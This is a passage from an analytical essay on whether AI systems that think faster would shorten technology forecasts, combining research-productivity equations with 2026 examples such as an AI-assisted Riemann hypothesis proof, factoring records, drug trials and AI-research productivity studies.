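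The physicist and the reader both thought it very likely that machines more impressive than bacteria could exist if designers were free to use any material. They disagreed more about a self-copying diamond factory, which the physicist gave a chance of 10% or less and the reader about 80%. This matters when reading a forecast, because diamond factories may never be built even if some other kind is.

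Putting each side's views into the formula shows why their dates differ. Below, the quoted timelines are 30 years for the believer and 60 for the physicist. The other values are illustrative, and the believer's w is chosen so that the formula gives Yudkowsky's week.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted timeline | 30 years | 60 years |
| Thinking share (f) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Speedup (s) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
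| Factor for shorter waiting (w) | 150 | 2 |
| Thinking that remains | 14 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Waiting that remains | 7 days | 15 years |

The sceptic's date is about 750 times as far away as the believer's. The longer quoted timeline accounts for a factor of 2, the larger share of waiting for a factor of 5, and the difference in w for a factor of 75. Both sides assume the same speedup in thought, so it doesn't contribute to the gap. Lowering s to 100 would add only about four months to the sceptic's 15 years, but would lengthen the believer's week to three and a half months.

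A w of 150 is hard to justify. In the examples above, perfect inference made the search 2.4 times as fast and simulation made a test three times as fast. If both gains applied to all the waiting, they would multiply to about 7. Parallel experiments and faster apparatus would then have to provide another factor of 20, before any molecular machines existed to help. A w of 5 to 10 is easier to defend, though still a guess. It gives four to seven months with the believer's other values, and three to six years with the sceptic's.

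## Asking whether more thinking time brings more progress

Dividing the thinking part of a forecast by s assumes that a subjective year of fast thinking achieves as much as a year of ordinary research. The best case for this assumption is a thought experiment. Suppose every researcher thinks ten times as fast, every instrument works ten times as fast, and every letter arrives in a tenth of the time. Nobody would notice any difference. The same people would make the same discoveries in the same order, and a century of discoveries would take ten years.

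In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They accept that if every process sped up equally, history would follow the same course. But a real speedup would not speed up human minds and institutions to match. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes, at ordinary thinking speed, to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. For the people involved, it would be as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

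So the argument is valid, but it depends on everything speeding up, including students' education and the birth of new researchers. Speeding up one part of the work may achieve very little. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that the doubling time in Moore's law would change from 18 months to 17 if Intel's engineers had much newer computers on their desks, and to 19 if they had much older ones, because computing power isn't their main constraint.

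The thought experiment also assumes the researchers stay the same. A fast AI workforce might instead be thousands of copies of one system, all with the same training and blind spots. A thousand years of its thinking could produce much less progress than a thousand years of human science, or much more if the system is better at research than people are.

### Serial depth

Yudkowsky says that what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is mostly time for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. The serial depth of a piece of work is the number of steps in it that must happen in order.

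Suppose a project consists of 240 steps that each take a month of thought and build on the step before. The project takes 20 years, and hiring more people doesn't shorten it. If the people working on it thought 10 times faster, it would take two years. If the 240 steps were instead separate guesses at the answer, 240 people could try them all in a month.

Most research is somewhere between these two cases. Yudkowsky points out that Intel could, with some difficulty, have hired twice as many researchers to try to release new chips twice as fast, but did not. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others that nobody had made yet. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. In either case, doubling the staff would not have halved the time between new chips.

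An experiment with AI systems shows more directly that one long stretch of work can beat several short ones. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 difficult tasks. The model either worked continuously, keeping its files and notes, or made six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1. Real colleagues would do better than the separate attempts because they share what they find.

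### The research equation

Economists have an equation that allows for both the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding new ideas. With a speedup added, it is

growth rate of A = s × α × N^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology.
- N is the number of researchers working side by side.
- α is a constant for how productive research is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers' efforts add up. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. A lower value means that they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
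- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, which economists call "fishing out".

The speedup s multiplies the rate of progress because each researcher does s years of work, in sequence, in each calendar year. The number of researchers, N, raises the rate only by a factor of N^λ. If λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 1,000^0.5 ≈ 32 times as fast, while a thousandfold speedup makes it 1,000 times as fast, until waiting becomes the limit. Matching that speedup just by adding researchers would take a million times as many.

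This makes it worth giving up some total output for speed. In the hypothetical cluster from earlier, the 50 fast copies would make about 1.7 times as much progress as the 450 slow ones, although they produce fewer tokens in total.

The value of λ is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which makes a thousand copies equivalent to a speedup of about 180, and they cite some evidence that λ is above 0.5. They also cite economists who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as research expands, because the most talented people become researchers first. Adding AI copies wouldn't lower average ability in this way, which suggests a λ closer to 1. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea.

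*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check. Its system splits a research problem among AI workers, and 15 workers used up a fixed token budget about 7 times faster than one. On one task, larger teams ended with almost the same result as the smallest. If that held generally, the speedup would imply a λ of about 0.7. But the best team size varied between tasks, and this team had a coordinator assigned to prevent duplication.

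### Harder ideas

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the strength of the fishing-out effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They estimate that the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. If λ is 0.75, their data imply a β of about 2.4, so each doubling of the technology level takes about five times (2^2.4) as much research as the one before.

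The thought experiment about history implicitly requires a growing workforce, because a century of ordinary progress depends on one. At 4% growth a year, the number of researchers increases about fifty-fold over a century. A community that thinks ten times as fast but never grows would therefore make less than a century's worth of progress in ten years.

We can calculate how far short. Suppose the number of researchers has been growing at a rate n and technology has been advancing steadily. From now on, the workforce stays the same size, but some change makes research m times as fast at first. For a speedup, m = s, and for a one-off increase in numbers, m is that increase to the power λ. Solving the equation shows that the progress made in t calendar years would ordinarily have taken

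D = ln(1 + λ·n·m·t)/(λ·n) years.

β cancels out because ideas get harder for both communities at the same level of technology. The table uses n = 4% and λ = 0.5, and ignores waiting.

| Change | Pace at the start | Ordinary progress in the first year | Ordinary progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many researchers | 32 times | 25 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 times the thinking speed | 1,000 times | 152 years | 265 years |

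At first, the fast researchers make 32 times as much progress as ordinary researchers, but after ten years they have made less than three times as much, because they reach the difficult ideas sooner. They do 10,000 years of thinking to make the progress that ordinary researchers make in 265 years.

How much this changes a timeline depends on what the forecaster assumed about the workforce. If a 20-year forecast assumes 4% annual growth in the number of researchers, a workforce of constant size would need about 25 subjective years to make the same progress, so dividing 20 by s is nearly right. For a 200-year forecast, it would need about 2,700 subjective years. A 2000-year forecast can't sensibly assume such growth, since it would end with more than 10³⁰ times as many researchers as today. If the forecaster meant 2000 years of work by a community of fixed size, no correction is needed. An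 AI workforce can also grow by running more copies, but only as fast as its owners can find chips for the copies or make the copies cheaper to run.

We can also estimate r, the factor by which the required thinking grows with each doubling in the Moore's law series. Bloom and colleagues found that by the mid-2010s, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that increase gives an r of about 1.15, so the series would reach infinity after 42 months instead of 36. This estimate still assumes that making chips requires only thinking. Software may be similar, since MacAskill and Moorhouse report that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled software efficiency. They give roughly even odds that AI systems improving their own software would accelerate progress.

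### A dog with a thousand years to think

In the research equation, every researcher-year is equally useful, whoever does the thinking. Vinge doubted this, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight. He thought the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He also expected a human-level mind sped up a million times to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years for the mind itself.

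More time wouldn't give the dog the concepts it needs. Yudkowsky makes the same point about people. Some people probably can't understand linear algebra. With endless patience and paper, such a person could work through a simulation of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra themselves.

A technology forecast depends on whether the remaining problems are beyond human concepts or just take people a long time. Yudkowsky notes that every future technology we can imagine seems to be within reach of human-level abstraction. He considers this weak evidence about technology in general, because we couldn't imagine the exceptions. But a quoted timeline always refers to something somebody has already imagined, so Vinge's objection is less serious in that case. The objection still applies, because people can describe a goal long before they have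 the ideas needed to reach it.

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) compared human inventors with evolution, a much less intelligent process. Evolution took "a trillion bird-years" to discover flight, whereas people needed only hundreds of person-years. If people needed 500 person-years, evolution used two billion times as much. Even if evolution had run a million times faster, it would still have needed a million bird-years.

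Minsky concluded that speed distinguishes intelligence, but he meant speed at solving new problems, not the speed of each step. He attributed people's advantage over evolution to dividing problems into parts, looking for causes, remembering what they have learned and planning ahead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution, which also had to produce muscles, nerves and eggs, while human inventors could watch birds. Still, a gap this large shows that searching in a better way can help far more than searching faster.

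### A year in a locked room

Even a capable human mind might waste its extra time if it were cut off from everyone else. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores this using a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes for every day outside, a 365-fold speedup. The door opens once per outside day, so anyone who enters must spend a full year inside without messages or deliveries.

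Branwen finds surprisingly few uses for it. A researcher whose only hard drive fails can't replace it until the year is over. Someone combining the results of published studies can't write to their authors for missing figures. Without other people to question their ideas, researchers can easily pursue an approach that won't work or reinvent something that is standard in another field. A group can make the same mistakes. Branwen thinks academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would almost certainly waste their talents. People in the chamber also keep ageing, so earning a dozen doctorates there would use up the best decades of their lives.

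Most of these problems would be much smaller for an emulation or other software mind. It could stay connected to the internet, where a page that loads in one second would take about six subjective minutes at a speedup of 365, which is irritating but much better than waiting up to a year. While it waited, it could work on something else or slow itself down. Many minds could run at the same speed and talk to one another, and none would age. Branwen suspects that people who dismiss fast minds are picturing someone locked in the chamber.

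These replies deal well with isolation and ageing but less well with blind alleys. A thousand fast colleagues are little help if they are copies of one mind and all find the same bad argument convincing. Outside critics would still respond at human speed. A community of minds that think differently, or one that tests its ideas often, would be less likely to spend a subjective century on a bad argument.

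### What AI systems do with more time

AI systems already spend long stretches working without making progress. Zhang and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that had a billion tokens to speed up a program for graphics chips. They made their last improvement after 231 million. From then on, they kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they ran no tools. In another project, two agents built the same feature and got the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

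In broader tests, extra time usually helps, but less and less. Across all 134 tasks in *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. The second doubling, from four hours to eight, added less than the first. Most attempts in a long run also bring little or no improvement. In one run, an agent trying to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves submitted 224 versions, of which 27 noticeably improved its best score.

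Scores can flatten even when a test leaves plenty of room for improvement. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested coding agents on projects that changed while they worked. Each doubling of the token budget, up to four million, added between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points to their success rate. Raising it from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, although the agents were still failing about nine times out of ten.

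Some of the flattening happens because agents stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on research and engineering tasks. In 66% of them, the agent ended the run itself, typically after about a third of the available time. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it was an improvement. Comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points, so more progress was possible. Early stopping explained about 28% of the slowdown late in the runs, and the rest came from slower progress by the agents that kept working.

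Better organisation can fix part of this. Zhang and colleagues' system keeps the results of every experiment outside the agents' conversations. A coordinator reads a summary and gives each worker a specific experiment, and every agent starts each round with a fresh memory. On four large programming tasks, the system was behind its best rival after a quarter of the budget but ahead at the end. When the task was to make a program run in fewer steps, it matched the best rival's final result with 93% fewer tokens. The benefit of more thinking time therefore depends on how the work is organised as well as on the model, and people can improve the organisation without making the model think faster.

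Organisation may help less when a problem needs a new idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran AI agents for three days on scientific problems and found that breakthroughs "do not scale with time alone". In one run, the last 60 hours made the results worse on data the agent hadn't seen. The one big success, a 99.5% reduction in error, came when an agent thought of using a neural network's answer as the starting point for a conventional solver. Four runs are too few to show how often a longer search would produce such an idea. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that new methods were rare, and that agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques.

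Progress also differs between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models for METR on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

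These limits are changing quickly. *EdgeBench* measured how much models improve during their first two hours on tasks where they all started at about the same level. That gain grew roughly eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026, doubling about every three months. Most of the long runs described here used models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may keep making progress for longer. But for now, a forecaster shouldn't count a subjective year of an AI system's work as a year of a research community's work without evidence from the relevant field.

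### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the research equation with forecasts of AI growth. They argue that once AI systems together match the world's human researchers, a century of technological progress in ten years is more likely than not. Their model treats AI as a growing number of researchers rather than as faster ones.

The model starts with a world in which the number of researchers grows 4% a year. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology then improves by 1.25% a year, and a century of progress means a hundred years at that rate. Making progress ten times as fast immediately takes about 21.5 times as much research effort (10^(1/0.75)). Because ideas keep getting harder to find, effort also has to grow by 40% a year to maintain the pace. After ten years, it has to be about 620 times its original level (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰), which MacAskill and Moorhouse round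 up to 1,000.

They expect AI to supply far more than that. When they wrote in 2025, the computing needed for a given level of AI ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year and reaches ten million times its starting level after a decade. The equation then gives more than 300 years of progress.

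Speeding up the workforce would take a smaller multiple than enlarging it. By the formula for D, with λ = 0.75, a workforce of fixed size would make a century of progress in ten years at a constant speedup of about 64. That is a little above the range of 5 to 50 estimated for existing AI systems, and the calculation again leaves out time spent waiting.

The model's weakest assumption is that thinking can substitute for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the problem and multiply the required increase in effort by ten to account for it, bringing it to a factor of 10,000. They support this with a version of the equation in which thinking counts for 70% of research and physical work for 30%. If physical work doesn't grow, that version requires about 7,400 times as much thinking, which is within the 10,000 they allow.

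However, this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. The economists' weak-links formula lets us drop that assumption. With the same 70% and 30% weights, and experiments fixed at their present level, unlimited thinking from the first day gives about 112 years of progress in the decade if ρ = −0.2, just enough for the claim, but only about 18 if ρ = −1, which is Amdahl's law. The result therefore depends on ρ, which nobody has measured for a change this large. More experiments would raise both figures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct people, and later robots, to run them.

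In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an alternative model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each added researcher has less to do because the remaining work must be done in sequence. The speed of progress then depends on the logarithm of effort. Ten million times as much effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas don't get harder to find. If ideas do get harder to find, they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

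They also argue that their conclusion could hold even if some fields made no progress, because overall progress is an average. Rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation might make up for a lack of progress in medicine or particle physics. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about technology as a whole, but it doesn't help someone forecasting a particular drug, which could still be 20 years away after a century's worth of progress in mathematics.

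## Checking the method against what AI has done so far

By the end of 2026, AI systems had done enough research to give the method a rough test. If the method is right, progress should have jumped where the work is nearly all thought, and changed much less where researchers mostly wait. This is largely what happened. Speed's share of the jump is harder to determine, because the AI systems also differed from human researchers in number and ability.

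### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of a formula called the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The work needed no laboratory, so its thinking share is about as high as that of any research.

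Most of the ideas for the proof came together in about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a related OpenAI result on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Dividing the 167 years the problem was open by those 41 days gives about 1,500, but this doesn't measure s. Far less work went into the problem than 167 years suggests, because hardly anyone was trying to solve it, as Howlett (2026) reported in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* six months before the proof. At 5 to 50 times human speed, 41 days amount to between seven months and six years of thought. Some mathematicians have spent longer than that on the problem, so speed alone can't explain the result.

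An attempt in August suggests that ability mattered more. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model's first 650 ideas all failed. On a second try, it directed about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, although an appendix from Anthropic puts the session at 54 hours. It didn't find a proof, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was 41.6%, and mathematicians had raised it by less than two percentage points since 1989.

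Anthropic did not expect the new technique to lead to a full proof, and Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had solved it. Nothing suggests that Claude wrote much faster in November than in August, so a stronger model, a better idea or better guidance must explain the progress.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person directing the work. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude got ahead of him only near the end. So for part of the six weeks, the project could go no faster than a human could read and reply.

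Checking the proof took a day. Alpöge released its 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it on 21 November. Human referees had spent about four years checking Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) provides another comparison. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. More people were reading by then, so the speedup wasn't due to the models alone.

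Understanding the new proof is taking longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians have "digested" them and puts this one last. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that distilling its ideas will take years. That forecast could also prove too slow, because within five days there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein confirmed this version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

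Forecasters had expected a much longer wait. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement, and that Tao had recently guessed 2050. We can't test the method by dividing these forecasts by s, because Tao was already assuming help from AI and the other forecasters may have been too.

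### Two algorithms and a set of mystery numbers

In October 2026, AI overturned two beliefs about how fast computers can solve standard problems. In the 3SUM problem, a computer must determine whether any three numbers in a list of n whole numbers add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, it must find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Known methods for this took about n³ steps.

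Most experts thought that nobody could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists the reasons. The first is that many people had tried and failed, which it concedes isn't mathematical evidence. Like some 2000-year forecasts, the belief partly reflected that nobody could see how to do it.

An internal Anthropic model found a proof that 3SUM can be solved in truly subquadratic time and APSP in truly subcubic time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens that proof, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The gain is tiny in practice. For 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, before counting overhead.

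Computer scientists had used the n³ method since 1962, but they had not spent 64 years thinking about how to beat it. Virginia Vassilevska Williams had been convinced since 2019 that a related conjecture was false and had an approach for refuting it. The approach failed on the first cases she tried. A student tried a few more, and nobody worked on the notes from those attempts after March 2023. The Anthropic model applied the same approach to a case where it worked. Vassilevska Williams later concluded that two short prompts to a publicly available model, with the notes and two older papers attached, would have been enough.

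For those three and a half years, nobody tried the idea again. A timeline can contain a lot of neglect like this, when nobody is working on an idea even though someone could be. AI systems can remove this delay because they are cheap and numerous enough to work through every half-finished idea, even if each system thinks no faster than a person.

Later the same month, an internal Claude model refuted a third belief, the exponential time hypothesis, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The website that hosts the paper includes a question for contributors about how much of it people understand, and the answer given is "some parts".

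The fastest success of the autumn was finding the origin of the "seed" numbers used to generate the elliptic curves in widely used US encryption standards. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the seeds' origin. Searchers followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that Claude took less than half an hour to work out that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result.

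At a speedup of 50, half an hour equals about one day of thought at human speed. People had spent far longer than that, but they were looking in the wrong place, so thinking faster would only have let them go through more joke phrases.

### Sixty copies and Fermat's Last Theorem

Numbers and speed are easiest to separate in a project when we know how long it took and how much text it produced. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, after reviewers had found a serious gap in an earlier version. A decade later, the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed translating the proof into a form that computers could check. In 2024, mathematicians began a joint effort to do this in Lean and expected it to take years.

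Anthropic reports that Claude did it in 11 days. Dozens of copies wrote 13 million lines of Lean, using about six billion tokens, with only occasional instructions from a person. Together they produced about 6,300 tokens a second, which is equivalent to about 61 copies writing without a break at the 103 tokens a second measured for Claude Fable 5.2. At that speed, one copy would have needed 1.8 years.

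A person reading those tokens at ordinary speed for 2,000 hours a year would take about 158 years. The copies processed them about 5,200 times as fast. Their speed and round-the-clock work account for a factor of about 85, and the number of copies for a further factor of 61. Reading is only a stand-in for the work a mathematician would do, but the comparison suggests that the number of copies mattered nearly as much as their speed.

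Adding copies helped only once they were well organised. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next.

### Choosing the successes

We hear about these problems because AI solved them. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, 706 according to Williams and 377 according to the Quanta article that Torres summarises. We can't tell from either number how many problems the company's models tried and failed to solve. Failures are rarely reported, though Anthropic's August post mentions 650 failed ideas.

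Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis differs from AI's earlier successes because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. The famous problems AI solved earlier may have been ones that happened to be easy for it. His argument is a good reason to give this proof more weight than the others, though it is still only one problem.

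Mathematics may also have advanced first for reasons unrelated to its high thinking share. A computer can check a proof with little computation, so a model can learn by trial and error from millions of attempts. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't transfer far beyond mathematics and coding. Progress would then be fast in mathematics and slow in medicine even if AI systems thought no faster than people. Running the same model at two speeds on the same open problems would be a fairer test of speed, but nobody seems to have published one.

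### Factoring large numbers

RSA, a common encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. From February 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

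Two factoring records were set in 16 days after six years without one, but fast thinking probably doesn't explain the jump. The agents used a known method, and most of the work is computation, which takes time even if an agent writes its code instantly. By the standard estimate for that method, factoring an 896-bit number takes almost seven times as much computing as factoring an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much as the 896-bit one.

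The agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. This shortened the waiting itself, which raises w. Once the software is ready, the next record depends mainly on how many chips someone is willing to use.

### Tumours, patients and power lines

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening took years, even though the AI itself is almost instantaneous. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. They then had to follow the women for two years to count the cancers that appeared between one screening and the next.

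In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* that cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group (82 cases compared with 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms.

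Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, but this couldn't shorten the trial. Doctors had to wait for tumours to grow, and because there were few cases, the trial needed a very large number of women. By the time the results came out, the software was nearly five years old. Anyone who insists on this kind of evidence will always be judging AI systems that are several generations old.

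AI can shorten one stage of drug development but mostly can't shorten several others. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. Insilico had a candidate in about 18 months, compared with the two and a half to four years it considers normal. Human safety trials began in early 2022. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., June 2025) reports the next stage, a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some.

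By then, testing the drug in people had taken more than twice as long as designing it, and it still needed larger trials. Designing it instantly would have saved at most another 18 months.

Amodei expects trials to shorten because AI will design drugs that work much better. The early results don't yet show that improvement. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase, well above the usual rate. The second phase tests whether a drug works, and about 40% of the AI-discovered drugs that reached it passed, which is close to the industry average. Only about ten drugs had reached that phase, and all of them came from older AI.

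Data centres are a useful contrast because people have shortened the waiting without faster minds. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI built one for 100,000 GPUs in Memphis. According to the company's page on the project, *Colossus*, construction took 122 days, after others had told xAI to expect 24 months. That makes w about 6. The company moved into an empty factory and brought in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. The turbines drew complaints about pollution.

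Waits can also get longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. A forecaster who assumes waits will stay the same could therefore be wrong in either direction.

| Work | Time before AI | Time with AI | What set the pace |
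|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years, with few people working on it | About six weeks for the main ideas | Thought, partly at human speed |
| Shortest paths | 64 years, including long neglect | Unknown | Someone trying the right case |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | 26 years since the standard | Under half an hour | Making the right guess |
| Computer-checked Fermat proof | Two years of joint work, unfinished | 11 days | Thought, shared among copies |
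| RSA factoring | Six years at 829 bits | Two records in 16 days | Computing |
| Mammography trial | No earlier equivalent | Almost five years | Waiting for cancers to appear |
| Rentosertib | 2.5 to 4 years for a typical design | 18 months for the design, then over three years of trials | Patients |
| Memphis data centre | 24 months expected | 122 days, with human planners | Construction and power |

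### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research should fall between mathematics and medicine, since it combines programming with long computations. The newest estimate, which Lifland and colleagues calculated in November 2026, is a speedup of 1.7 for AI progress as a whole. Individual researchers report much larger gains. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its technical staff thought the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

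We can apply Amdahl's law to that estimate. If making researchers 40 times as productive would only double the pace, and the waiting stays the same, then the thinking share f is about 0.51. A fourfold gain in productivity would then make research about 1.6 times as fast. That figure is close to the estimate by Lifland and colleagues, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the two figures describe different months and use different definitions of progress. An f of 0.51 is also near the bottom of the range of 0.5 to 0.95 implied by Forethought's interviews.

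Controlled trials find smaller gains than staff report, but they have lagged behind the technology. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, from February 2026, describes a trial with 57 open-source programmers. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. The ten who had taken part in an earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers refused to join a study that might require them to work without AI, or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

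*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, from December 2025, surveyed 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, who thought AI made them about 50% more productive. Such self-assessments can be badly wrong, as METR had found in its first trial.

That trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Programmers who know a project well have the least to gain from help, and the tools were much weaker than those of late 2026.

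Larger or simpler trials had found gains even with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combined experiments with 4,867 programmers at three companies. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to write a small web server, and those with an assistant took 56% less time. All these trials tested people working with an assistant, so they provide little evidence about agents that do a day's work alone.

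Much faster programming may only slightly speed up a project that depends on training runs. Suppose a researcher takes two days to write the code for an experiment, the training run takes ten days, and analysing the results takes another two. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 14 days to 12.2. If the coding and analysis both became instant, the cycle would still take ten days, so the research would go only 1.4 times as fast.

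Faster programmers could use the time they save to run more small-scale experiments, as Forethought's interviewees suggested, or to rewrite the training software so that the training run finishes sooner. The trials time single tasks, so they don't measure either benefit. To find out whether research has sped up, one would have to measure how fast AI systems improve, but that also depends on how many chips the companies buy.

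### The economy as a whole

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the average since the 1940s. At that rate, productivity doubles in about 33 years. In the same month, a mathematician and an AI system released a proof that no one had been able to find since 1859.

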